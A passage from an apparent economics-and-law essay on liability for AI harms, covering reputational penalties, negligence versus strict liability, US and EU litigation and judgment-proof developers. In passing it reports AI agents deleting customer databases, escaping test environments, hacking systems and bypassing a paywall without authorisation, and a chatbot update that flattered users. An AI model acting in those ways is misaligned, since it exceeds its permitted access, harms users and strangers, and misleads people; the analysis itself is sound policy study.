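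Jovanovic's more recent *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* estimates how much reputation is worth to a firm. In its model, customers take a recall as a sign that the company has not tried hard enough. The company's price and value drop, then climb steadily until the next defect. Fitted to data on recalls and share prices, the model implies that reputation accounts for 8.3 per cent of a firm's value. The risk of losing it is a real incentive, but welfare in the model still reaches only about a quarter of the best achievable level.

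### Harm to strangers

A factory that poisons a river usually hurts people who never bought anything from it. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 to test whether markets punish this kind of harm too. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent over two days when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58 per cent when the authorities brought charges.

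Share prices fell on the news, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and they were greater where the eventual fine or damages award was greater. They did not depend on the type of harm. After subtracting the legal costs, Karpoff and colleagues found a reputational loss that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this result and then repeated the study with newer cases. Share prices fell by less in the newer cases, and there was still no significant reputational penalty on average.

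Companies that deceive their own investors, by contrast, suffer large reputational losses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, which uses a similar method to study false accounts, puts the reputational loss at more than seven and a half times the legal penalty. It defines this loss as the fall in future earnings when investors, customers and suppliers demand different terms. A company that has lied to its lenders has to borrow from them again, whereas a polluter may never need anything from the people downstream.

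The pattern holds best at the two extremes, where fraud against investors brings a large reputational loss and pollution brings none that researchers can detect. Harm to customers falls somewhere in between, since the airline results are weak and the recall results are disputed. The comparison also mixes different kinds of wrongdoing. False accounts are usually deliberate and show that managers are dishonest, while a crash or a spill may show only bad luck. This difference, rather than who was hurt, may explain some of the gap in reputational losses.

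The pollution results count against Hanson's expectation that people will punish organisations that have hurt somebody else. People may well disapprove of polluters, but any disapproval has cost the companies' shareholders too little to measure.

### AI companies after public failures

The failures that made headlines in 2025 and early 2026 had little visible effect on the business figures of the companies responsible. Replit's coding agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025. In September the company announced $250 million of new investment and said its annualised revenue had risen from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users and approve of bad ideas. The company reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March and 700 million in August.

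On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced posts praising Hitler. Six days later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. But *Wired* reported that after the posts, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, dropped xAI from a deal it was about to announce. The agency reached an agreement with xAI that September, so its punishment of the company was a delay of weeks.

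Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 6 January xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably committed most of this before the story spread, so the funding round is weak evidence that they didn't mind. Within days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The victims were mostly people in the photographs rather than paying customers. Governments did more to punish the company than its investors did.

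None of these figures shows what would have happened without the failure. If Replit had lost a tenth of its business because of the deleted database, it would otherwise have reached about $167 million instead of $150 million, and outsiders could not have seen the difference. Air travel was predictable enough for Borenstein and Zimmerman to estimate how many passengers were lost. Demand for AI was growing too fast for a comparable estimate, and Replit, OpenAI and xAI had no publicly traded shares at the time. The figures do rule out a loss of customers large enough to stop the growth.

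### Why customers stay

Customers can punish a supplier by leaving only if they have a better alternative. If only a few companies sell a model good enough for the job, and all of them have had embarrassing failures, one more failure gives customers little reason to prefer a rival. Having few suppliers also has an opposite effect, since each can charge a larger premium and so has more to lose, but this restrains a supplier only if its customers can stop paying the premium.

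Changing supplier costs money as well. Suppose a business has built its software and trained its staff around one model, and moving to a safer one would cost $2 million. If the move would reduce its accident losses by $100,000 a year, that saving is worth $1 million today at an interest rate of 10 per cent, so the business stays. The supplier can therefore let its product become somewhat more dangerous than its rivals' before it loses the customer.

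Customers also need to know whom to blame. Klein and Leffler assume that buyers can identify the maker of each product, and note that otherwise one firm's bad work reduces the whole industry's sales. When a Cursor agent running Claude deleted PocketOS's database, the affected rental businesses might have blamed PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider. The travellers in Tsoy's example blame the travel agency, and may not know which company's model its chatbot uses.

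In Klein and Leffler's analysis, a firm that cheats also cannot start again under a new name. An AI developer can come close to doing so by withdrawing the model that failed and releasing another a few weeks later. Customers may be right to accept the new model if it is safer, but they have to take the developer's word for that until the model has a record of its own.

The threat of losing customers can even make failures harder to discover. The company in the coding-agent example has $200 million at stake if customers learn that it skipped the tests, so it has good reason to spend money on hiding this from them. A larger premium makes both care and secrecy more valuable to the company. For accidents inside the developer's offices, which no customer sees, secrecy may be much cheaper than care.

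When the victims are strangers, customers may know all about the failure and still have no selfish reason to leave. Suppose a failure costs strangers $900 million, and a tenth of the company's customers care enough to leave for good. The company then loses $20 million of its $200 million premium, or about two cents for every dollar of harm.

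## Legal liability for harm to others

A court can make a company pay people it has harmed, even if they were never its customers. Hanson relies on this liability for machines that can hurt bystanders. In the example of the AI company's risky release, a failure would cost outsiders $900 million. If they could recover all of it, the company's stake L would rise from $100 million to $1 billion, and it would spend $7.82 million on precaution, the best amount for the company and outsiders combined.

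Victims seldom recover all their losses, because some never sue and others lose in court. The table shows the company's best choice for different shares of the outsiders' losses it might expect to pay.

| Share the company expects to pay | Its stake | Spending on precaution | Chance of failure | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | $3.22m | 2% | $23.22m |
| One-tenth | $190m | $4.50m | 1.05% | $15.03m |
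| Half | $550m | $6.63m | 0.36% | $10.26m |
| All | $1,000m | $7.82m | 0.2% | $9.82m |

The first part of the compensation does the most to reduce the total cost to everyone. When victims recover half of their losses, that cost is within $0.44 million of the minimum, although a failure is still nearly twice as likely as it would be at the minimum. This assumes that the company could pay $900 million.

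### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, according to Shavell, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

The best-known test of negligence comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. To decide whether its owner should have kept somebody on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than PL.

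Economists apply the test to each further step of care. In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), an accident would cause a loss of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by 5, so an injurer who takes no care is negligent. High care costs another 3 but lowers the chance only to 8 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by just 2, so the law should not require it.

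If the AI company raises its spending on precaution from $3.22 million to $7.82 million, the extra $4.60 million reduces expected losses by $18 million. A court applying Hand's test correctly would therefore set the standard at $7.82 million. If the company meets the standard, it pays no damages and its total expected cost is $8.02 million. If it spends any less, it must also pay for outsiders' losses and its expected cost exceeds $9.82 million, so it meets the standard. Under strict liability it would choose the same level of care, at an expected cost of $9.82 million. The $1.8 million difference is the harm that remains even when the company is careful, which victims bear under negligence and the company bears under strict liability.

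This difference affects whether the company releases the system at all. Suppose the release would earn $9 million before these costs and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the company would make $0.98 million, so it would release the system even though the total costs to the company and everyone else exceed the earnings by $0.82 million. Under strict liability, the company would bear that $0.82 million loss itself, so it would cancel the release.

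Shavell proves the general result. Let x* be the best level of care, measured by its cost. Under negligence, an injurer repeats an activity until the benefit from one more round falls to x*. The injurer should stop sooner, when the benefit falls to x* + p(x*)h, where p(x*)h is the expected harm that remains despite that care. Only strict liability makes the injurer count this second term. A court could in principle call too much activity negligent, but it would have to know how much is right. A judge can ask whether an AI company tested a model properly, but would find it much harder to decide whether the company should have released two models last year instead of four, or run a thousand agents instead of ten thousand.

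Courts also need less information to apply strict liability, because they have to observe only the harm. To apply negligence correctly, they must also know how much care the injurer took and how much would have been best. The negligence standard cannot cover care that courts cannot observe, so the injurer has no legal reason to take it. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, an example might be how attentively its staff read test logs.

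The argument for strict liability is weaker when victims can protect themselves. A business that expects to recover every loss has no reason to keep its backups where an AI agent cannot delete them. Courts can encourage such precautions by refusing damages to careless victims, but careful victims would still be compensated, so they may do too much of whatever exposes them to the risk. No rule of this kind leads both sides to choose the right level of activity. Shavell advises choosing the rule according to whose activity it matters more to restrain. When an AI agent attacks the computers of a firm that never used it, it is plainly more important to restrain the developer's or the user's activity.

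### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence case, a person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm.

A defendant's legal duty depends partly on what it could have foreseen. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Developers can make the same argument about their own agents, since nobody tells an agent to break into a particular company.

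To show a breach, the victim usually needs to identify something the developer should have done differently. An expert can find the faulty line in an ordinary program's code. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that this is impossible with a large language model, because no programmer wrote the instruction that produced a given answer. This makes it hard to argue that a feasible alternative design would have prevented the harm. The best evidence is likely to be the developer's own test results, which the victim can get only through the court.

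Claims for defective products, which American lawyers call strict liability claims, avoid only part of this problem. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness in the ordinary sense but must still prove a defect, which for a faulty design often means showing that a safer design was available. These claims are therefore much closer to negligence than to the strict liability in Shavell's model, where the victim has to prove only the harm and who caused it.

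Causation becomes harder to prove as more firms and machines take part. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave a lawful and very general instruction, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the system's independence shields everyone who profited from it. They propose that courts treat the system's design, including its safeguards, as evidence of what the people behind it intended and foresaw.

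Courts can let a suit proceed against several firms when they are closely linked. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had been talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The judge kept Google and the app's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the suit, says the judge accepted allegations that Google gave the app significant help and knew of the dangers.

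Companies whose contribution to a harm is more distant escape liability altogether. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes a powerful model. Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI rushes to stay ahead, and the rush leads to an accident. No court would make the first company pay, although its decision to publish raised the risk.

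The last element, recoverable harm, excludes many of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause. In most US states, a stranger cannot recover purely financial losses for negligence unless there was also an injury or damage to property. For example, when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, a rental business that lost a weekend's bookings would probably have had no negligence claim against the developer. PocketOS itself had contracts with its suppliers, but software contracts commonly cap damages, for example at the last year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that paid $6,000 that year and lost $1 million could recover at most $6,000. Contract terms do not bind strangers, so the cap would not limit a claim by an injured passer-by.

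Some failures cause little damage that a court could put a monetary value on. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gave police in Philadelphia a false report and bypassed a paywall protecting vote counts in Georgia. Each would be a loss of control if the agent's owner had not wanted it and could not promptly stop it, but the damages might amount to a few hours of someone's working time.

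### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

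Several provisions help victims prove their claims. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the victim has made a plausible case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove them. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. Contract terms cannot take away the victim's rights.

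The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, unless the property or data is used only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim, so PocketOS could not have claimed as a company, and the data it lost was business data. Manufacturers also keep a defence that matters for new technology. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence.

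The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by helping victims, including businesses, to prove claims based on fault. Governments and the European Parliament did not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. National law, which differs from country to country, governs fault-based claims.

### American cases and bills

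American courts have decided much less. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that they have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. *Garcia* was the first prominent sign of a change for chatbots. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue and was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. According to National Law Review, the court found the app to be a product for claims about its design, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether the app is a product as a question that is still open. The case settled before the plaintiff had to prove a defect.

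One early case did reach a judgment, in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued the company after a journalist received a ChatGPT answer stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could be wrong, and Walters could show neither negligence nor any actual loss.

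The largest group of injury claims is in San Francisco, where a judge has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The families and users say that ChatGPT encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions. Five of the eight cases described in the motion to combine them concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and product liability does not normally apply to services. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expects to be added to the group. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that at the start of December it was still unsettled whether the law can hold the company responsible.

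In April 2026, a federal court declined to dismiss a separate suit against OpenAI by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling dealt with the suit's overlap with a state-court case and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

State governments may have an easier task than families, because consumer-protection law concerns what a company told the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Most of their examples involve suicide, violence and bad medical advice, but the states also cite agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. Iowa makes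 a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a loss of control inside the developer's own offices.

Legislators have moved both to expand and to limit liability for harm caused by AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one form of the shield that Mukherjee and Chang describe, but victims must still prove the rest of their case. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make with the developers' tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Neither bill had become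 law as the current Congress entered its last weeks.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, and are not asking for damages (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

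The suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that frontier development is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers public health or interferes with people's use of their property. As evidence, they cite agents that escaped from test environments, as well as statements by the companies themselves. For example, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

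A private plaintiff can use this law only after losing money or property because of the practice it complains about. The four organisations say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. However, the plaintiffs must also show that these particular companies caused the expense.

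Because the suit asks the court to act before the harm, it could restrain even risks too large for damages to deter. But the judge would have to decide how much frontier development is acceptable, and courts normally avoid ruling on how much of an activity to allow. The plaintiffs argue that none is acceptable. An order would also leave developers outside the case free to continue. The suit's heavy use of executives' warnings could also lead companies to say less about the risks they see, since they might expect their statements to be used against them in court.

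Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida has asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

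### Whether liability makes firms more careful

No comparable record exists yet for AI, but hospitals offer some evidence. They are large organisations that can usually pay damages, and American states have changed their liability at different times. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They compared the rate of harmful events in hospitals, such as infections and instruments left inside patients, with the rate in states that had not changed their law. Safety gradually worsened in the states with new caps, even for events that rarely lead to lawsuits. This suggests that hospitals had cut back on safety in general, though it could also mean that something else had changed in those states.

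Frakes and Gruber (2019) found a less favourable effect of liability in *Defensive Medicine*. American soldiers could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families, treated in the same hospitals, could. The study compared the two groups and also used the closure of base hospitals, which moved patients to civilian ones. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, and patients did no worse on any outcome the study measured. Some of the care that liability encourages is therefore probably wasted. The two results are compatible if the threat of lawsuits leads hospitals both to adopt useful safety systems and to order unnecessary tests.

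A rich company can also understand its liability and cause the harm anyway. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) uses internal documents from trials to study DuPont's release of a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars, but Shapira and Zingales reject ignorance and bad management as explanations. At the time, the company could reasonably expect to avoid detection for long enough that polluting was the profitable choice. It controlled most of the information that victims, regulators and customers would have needed. An AI developer has similar control over information when a model misbehaves during internal testing.

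### The case against heavy liability

Liability can also make a company too careful. Suppose courts overestimate the harm and the AI company expects to pay outsiders $1.8 billion instead of $900 million. It then spends $9.11 million on precaution, and the cost to everyone rises by only $0.34 million. The greater danger is that the company gives up useful work. Its own expected cost is now $11.11 million, so it would cancel a release that earned $10.5 million, even though the release would have been worth making if damages were correct.

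Accurate damages can also discourage a worthwhile release if the company receives only part of the benefit. A release that earns the company $9 million and brings its users another $3 million is worth more than the $9.82 million it costs everyone, but a strictly liable company would cancel it. Weil replies that a subsidy, which in this case need only be $1 million, is a better remedy than exempting developers from liability for harming people. On this view, an exemption makes sense only if liability would eliminate more benefit than risk and governments had no better way to reward the benefit. An exemption also gives the largest advantage to the companies that impose the most risk, regardless of how much good their products do. The reply is convincing in principle, though it requires a government that can tell which AI work deserves a subsidy.

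Weil also argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better safety practices, which matters when nobody yet knows how to make a technology safe. A negligence rule requires developers only to follow established practices, whereas under strict liability they must pay for accidents even if they followed those practices.

Judges and juries make mistakes about care as well as harm. A company that does not know where a court will set the standard of care may spend much more on precautions than the standard requires, because falling slightly short could make it liable for all the harm. Strict liability removes this uncertainty, but courts must still work out what caused the harm and how much it cost. The proposal to award punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened would require much harder estimates.

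Lawsuits are also expensive. If every dollar that victims received cost another dollar in lawyers' fees and court time, strict liability would add about $1.8 million to the expected cost of each release in the example. That is much less than the $13.40 million saved by moving from no liability to full liability. The legal expense is harder to justify when a company already has other strong reasons to be careful. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that for widely sold products, customers and regulators often supply most of the incentive, so the costs of liability may exceed its benefits. Their argument concerns harm to a product's buyers and is much less persuasive for harm to strangers, whose losses have little effect on sales.

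Courts may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Weil accepts this concern and wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, because developers respond to the damages they expect rather than those courts eventually award. Lawsuits have so far given developers little guidance. *Garcia*, for example, was settled without a ruling on what Character Technologies should have done differently.

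## Owners who cannot pay and systems without an owner

Even if a court acts quickly and measures the harm correctly, it cannot collect money that the defendant does not have. Economists and lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if they could not pay the full damages a court might award. Limited liability makes this common among companies, because victims usually cannot claim from the shareholders.

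### How assets limit the incentive

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects precaution. An owner cannot lose more than its total assets, including the system that might fail, so it acts as if the loss were those assets or the total harm, whichever is smaller. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 the same as one that costs $30,000.

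In the example of the AI company's risky release, a failure costs the company $100 million and outsiders $900 million. If the company has $300 million in total, under strict liability it spends $5.42 million on precaution and leaves a 0.67 per cent chance of failure. It would be best for everyone if the company spent $7.82 million, which would reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent.

The company would still spend $5.42 million on precaution if a failure cost $1 trillion, and the expected loss to everyone would be about $6.7 billion. The best amount to spend would be about $21.6 million, which would reduce the chance of a failure to two in a million. The additional $16 million would remove almost all of the expected loss.

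The company gains nothing by making a catastrophe smaller unless it can bring the loss below $300 million. An emergency shutdown system that turned a $1 trillion failure into a $1 billion one would save the company nothing. The company also has too little reason to cancel the release. Its own expected cost is $7.42 million, so it would go ahead with a release that earned $8 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

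A negligence rule works better for owners in the middle of the range. The table assumes that a failure costs $1 billion in total and that courts set the standard of care at $7.82 million.

| Owner's total assets | Spending under strict liability | Chance of failure | Spending under negligence | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $3.22m | 2% | $3.22m | 2% |
| $300m | $5.42m | 0.67% | $5.42m | 0.67% |
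| $500m | $6.44m | 0.4% | $7.82m | 0.2% |
| $1,000m | $7.82m | 0.2% | $7.82m | 0.2% |

An owner whose only asset is the system behaves as if there were no liability. Under a negligence rule, an owner starts to take full care once it has about $407 million, well below the $1 billion of harm. At that level, being careless and meeting the standard have the same expected cost, $8.02 million. A careless owner spends $6.02 million and expects to lose $2 million, while one that meets the standard spends $7.82 million and expects to lose $0.20 million, because it no longer has to pay outsiders anything.

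The last $1.80 million of spending is worthwhile because it frees the owner from liability. Under strict liability, the same money would only make a payment less likely, and would reduce the expected loss to $0.81 million instead of $0.20 million. Shavell proves that the threshold is always below the harm, but it rises with the harm. For a $1 trillion failure on this curve, the threshold would be about $368 billion.

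### Poorer owners who take more care

These results assume that the owner cares only about average outcomes. A risk-averse owner minds losing everything more than the sum alone would suggest. Shavell notes that under strict liability, a risk-averse injurer with just enough to pay for the harm would presumably take more care than is best, and the same could hold for one with somewhat less. In *A Note on Judgment Proofness and Risk Aversion* (2007), the economist Tim Friehe found that risk-averse injurers who cannot pay in full may still be too careful.

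If a founder's whole fortune is the $300 million company, losing it might feel as bad to them as losing $1.2 billion would to an owner who cares only about average outcomes. The company would then spend $8.19 million, slightly more than the best amount, but it would spend the same amount even if a failure cost $1 trillion.

Shareholders who spread their savings over many companies can bear the loss of one, so this kind of caution is more likely in a small private firm than in a large listed one.

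Money spent on precaution also leaves less for victims to collect if the company goes bankrupt, so the victims in effect pay for part of the precaution. This can encourage the company to take care when failure is likely, but it makes almost no difference when the chance of failure is 0.67 per cent.

### Debt, subsidiaries and small firms

A rich owner can reduce the wealth that accident victims can claim. Suppose a company with $1 billion of assets borrows $700 million, pledges its assets to the lender, and pays the cash to its shareholders. Victims normally cannot reach that cash, and the company has only $300 million left after the debt. The amount that is best for the company to spend on precaution falls from $7.82 million to $5.42 million, and its chance of failure more than triples.

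A lender with collateral has little reason to object, because it collects before accident victims do. A lender without collateral would have to share the remaining assets with the victims, so it might charge more or insist on precautions. Courts can sometimes reverse a payout that left a company unable to meet its debts, but they are less likely to do so if an unexpected accident happens years later.

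A company can also hand its dangerous work to a separate firm with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared how fast the number of small companies grew in different American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for workplace diseases was increasing. The number grew faster in industries that exposed more workers to carcinogens, and they estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations by about 20 per cent. Workplace cancers can take decades to appear, by which time a small firm may have closed. But the study did not measure whether workers were worse off, and hazardous industries may have had other reasons to split into smaller firms.

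Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, had a better test, because a court changed the rules for some companies and not others. Under the American Superfund law, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters clean up toxic sites. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, but the agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco. Both went bankrupt, and the agency recovered a fraction of its claims.

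Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely could have done so. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court decided that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere.

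Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas before and after the ruling, looking at plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants whose parents gained protection increased their releases of toxic waste into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the other plants. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the companies seem to have taken less care rather than just produced more.

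The increase came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay, as Shavell's theory predicts. Investors seem to have valued the protection, since shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 per cent around the court's hearing. The effect on pollution is modest, perhaps because regulators still enforced other rules. An AI developer could seek the same protection by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money. If American courts applied the reasoning of *Bestfoods* to AI, the parent would escape liability only if its own staff did not run the system.

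When a company is close to failing, debt can also lead its shareholders to favour risks that lose money on average. Suppose an AI company has $100 million and must repay $120 million next year. If it does nothing, the lenders take everything. A rushed release has an even chance of earning $60 million or losing $80 million. On average it loses $10 million, but the shareholders keep $40 million if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, so they favour the release.

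Economists disagree about how often companies gamble like this. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found such behaviour and several that did not. In their own data, the increase in pollution came mostly from plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. That is consistent with gambling, but those companies may instead have been short of cash for new equipment.

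### Texas drillers

The best evidence on owners who cannot pay comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made drillers buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licence, and the order of renewals was close to random. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) therefore compares firms that already faced the rule with similar firms that did not yet.

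About 6 per cent of producers left the market at once. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers then broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers broke them about as often as before. A general change in the industry or enforcement would probably have affected both groups. Large drillers already had enough assets at stake to make them careful, so the new rule gave them no reason to change.

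Small drillers also produced less. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production, and some high-cost drilling stopped altogether. Boomhower thinks the drilling that stopped may have done more harm than good. Shavell predicted this kind of excess activity from firms that could stay in business only because somebody else would pay for the damage.

Small drillers improved as a group both because practices got better and because the worst firms left. A similar rule for AI might also work partly by forcing some companies to close. The closures would reduce risk only if the companies that left were more dangerous than those that replaced them.

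### What a frontier developer could pay

Companies that train the most capable AI models are much richer than Texan drillers. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the company itself sold most of the shares.

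The $1.5 trillion is roughly what shareholders could lose, so it determines how careful they want the company to be. Victims could collect much less, because most of the market value is profits that investors hope for in later years, and these would disappear if a disaster ended the business. The money available soon after a failure would be closer to the $146.6 billion plus most of the proceeds of the share sale, or at most about $228 billion.

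Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of these contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. Anthropic has warned that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, make debts due early and threaten its access to computers (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A very large court award could therefore destroy much of the wealth meant to pay it. The same fixed payments could bring Anthropic close to insolvency if its sales disappointed, and its shareholders might then favour riskier releases.

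Anthropic can easily pay for most of the harm that AI has done so far. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement amounts to about 1 per cent of its available money. Its insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Any damages for that would probably be smaller than the settlement. Anthropic could also pay for a much larger computer failure, such as the NotPetya malware of 2017, which the White House estimated did about $10 billion of damage. It could even cover the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one of the most expensive industrial accidents on record, which cost BP about $65 billion.

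Anthropic names biology as an area where misuse of AI could do even greater harm than cyberattacks, but it could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. That is more than 100 times the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available at the end of September, and more than ten times its market value of $1.5 trillion. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, the available money would cover fewer than 15,000 deaths, and the full market value would cover only 150,000.

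In the prospectus it gave investors before the share sale, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

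*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the end of June only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model may have only a few million dollars and can still put a capable agent on the internet. The limit on assets therefore matters for small companies that could cause moderate harm and for companies of any size that could cause a catastrophe. It hardly matters for a rich developer facing an ordinary lawsuit.

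Anthropic has one duty that does not depend on its ability to pay. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct materially affects, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so an injured outsider cannot.

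### Disasters that leave no claim

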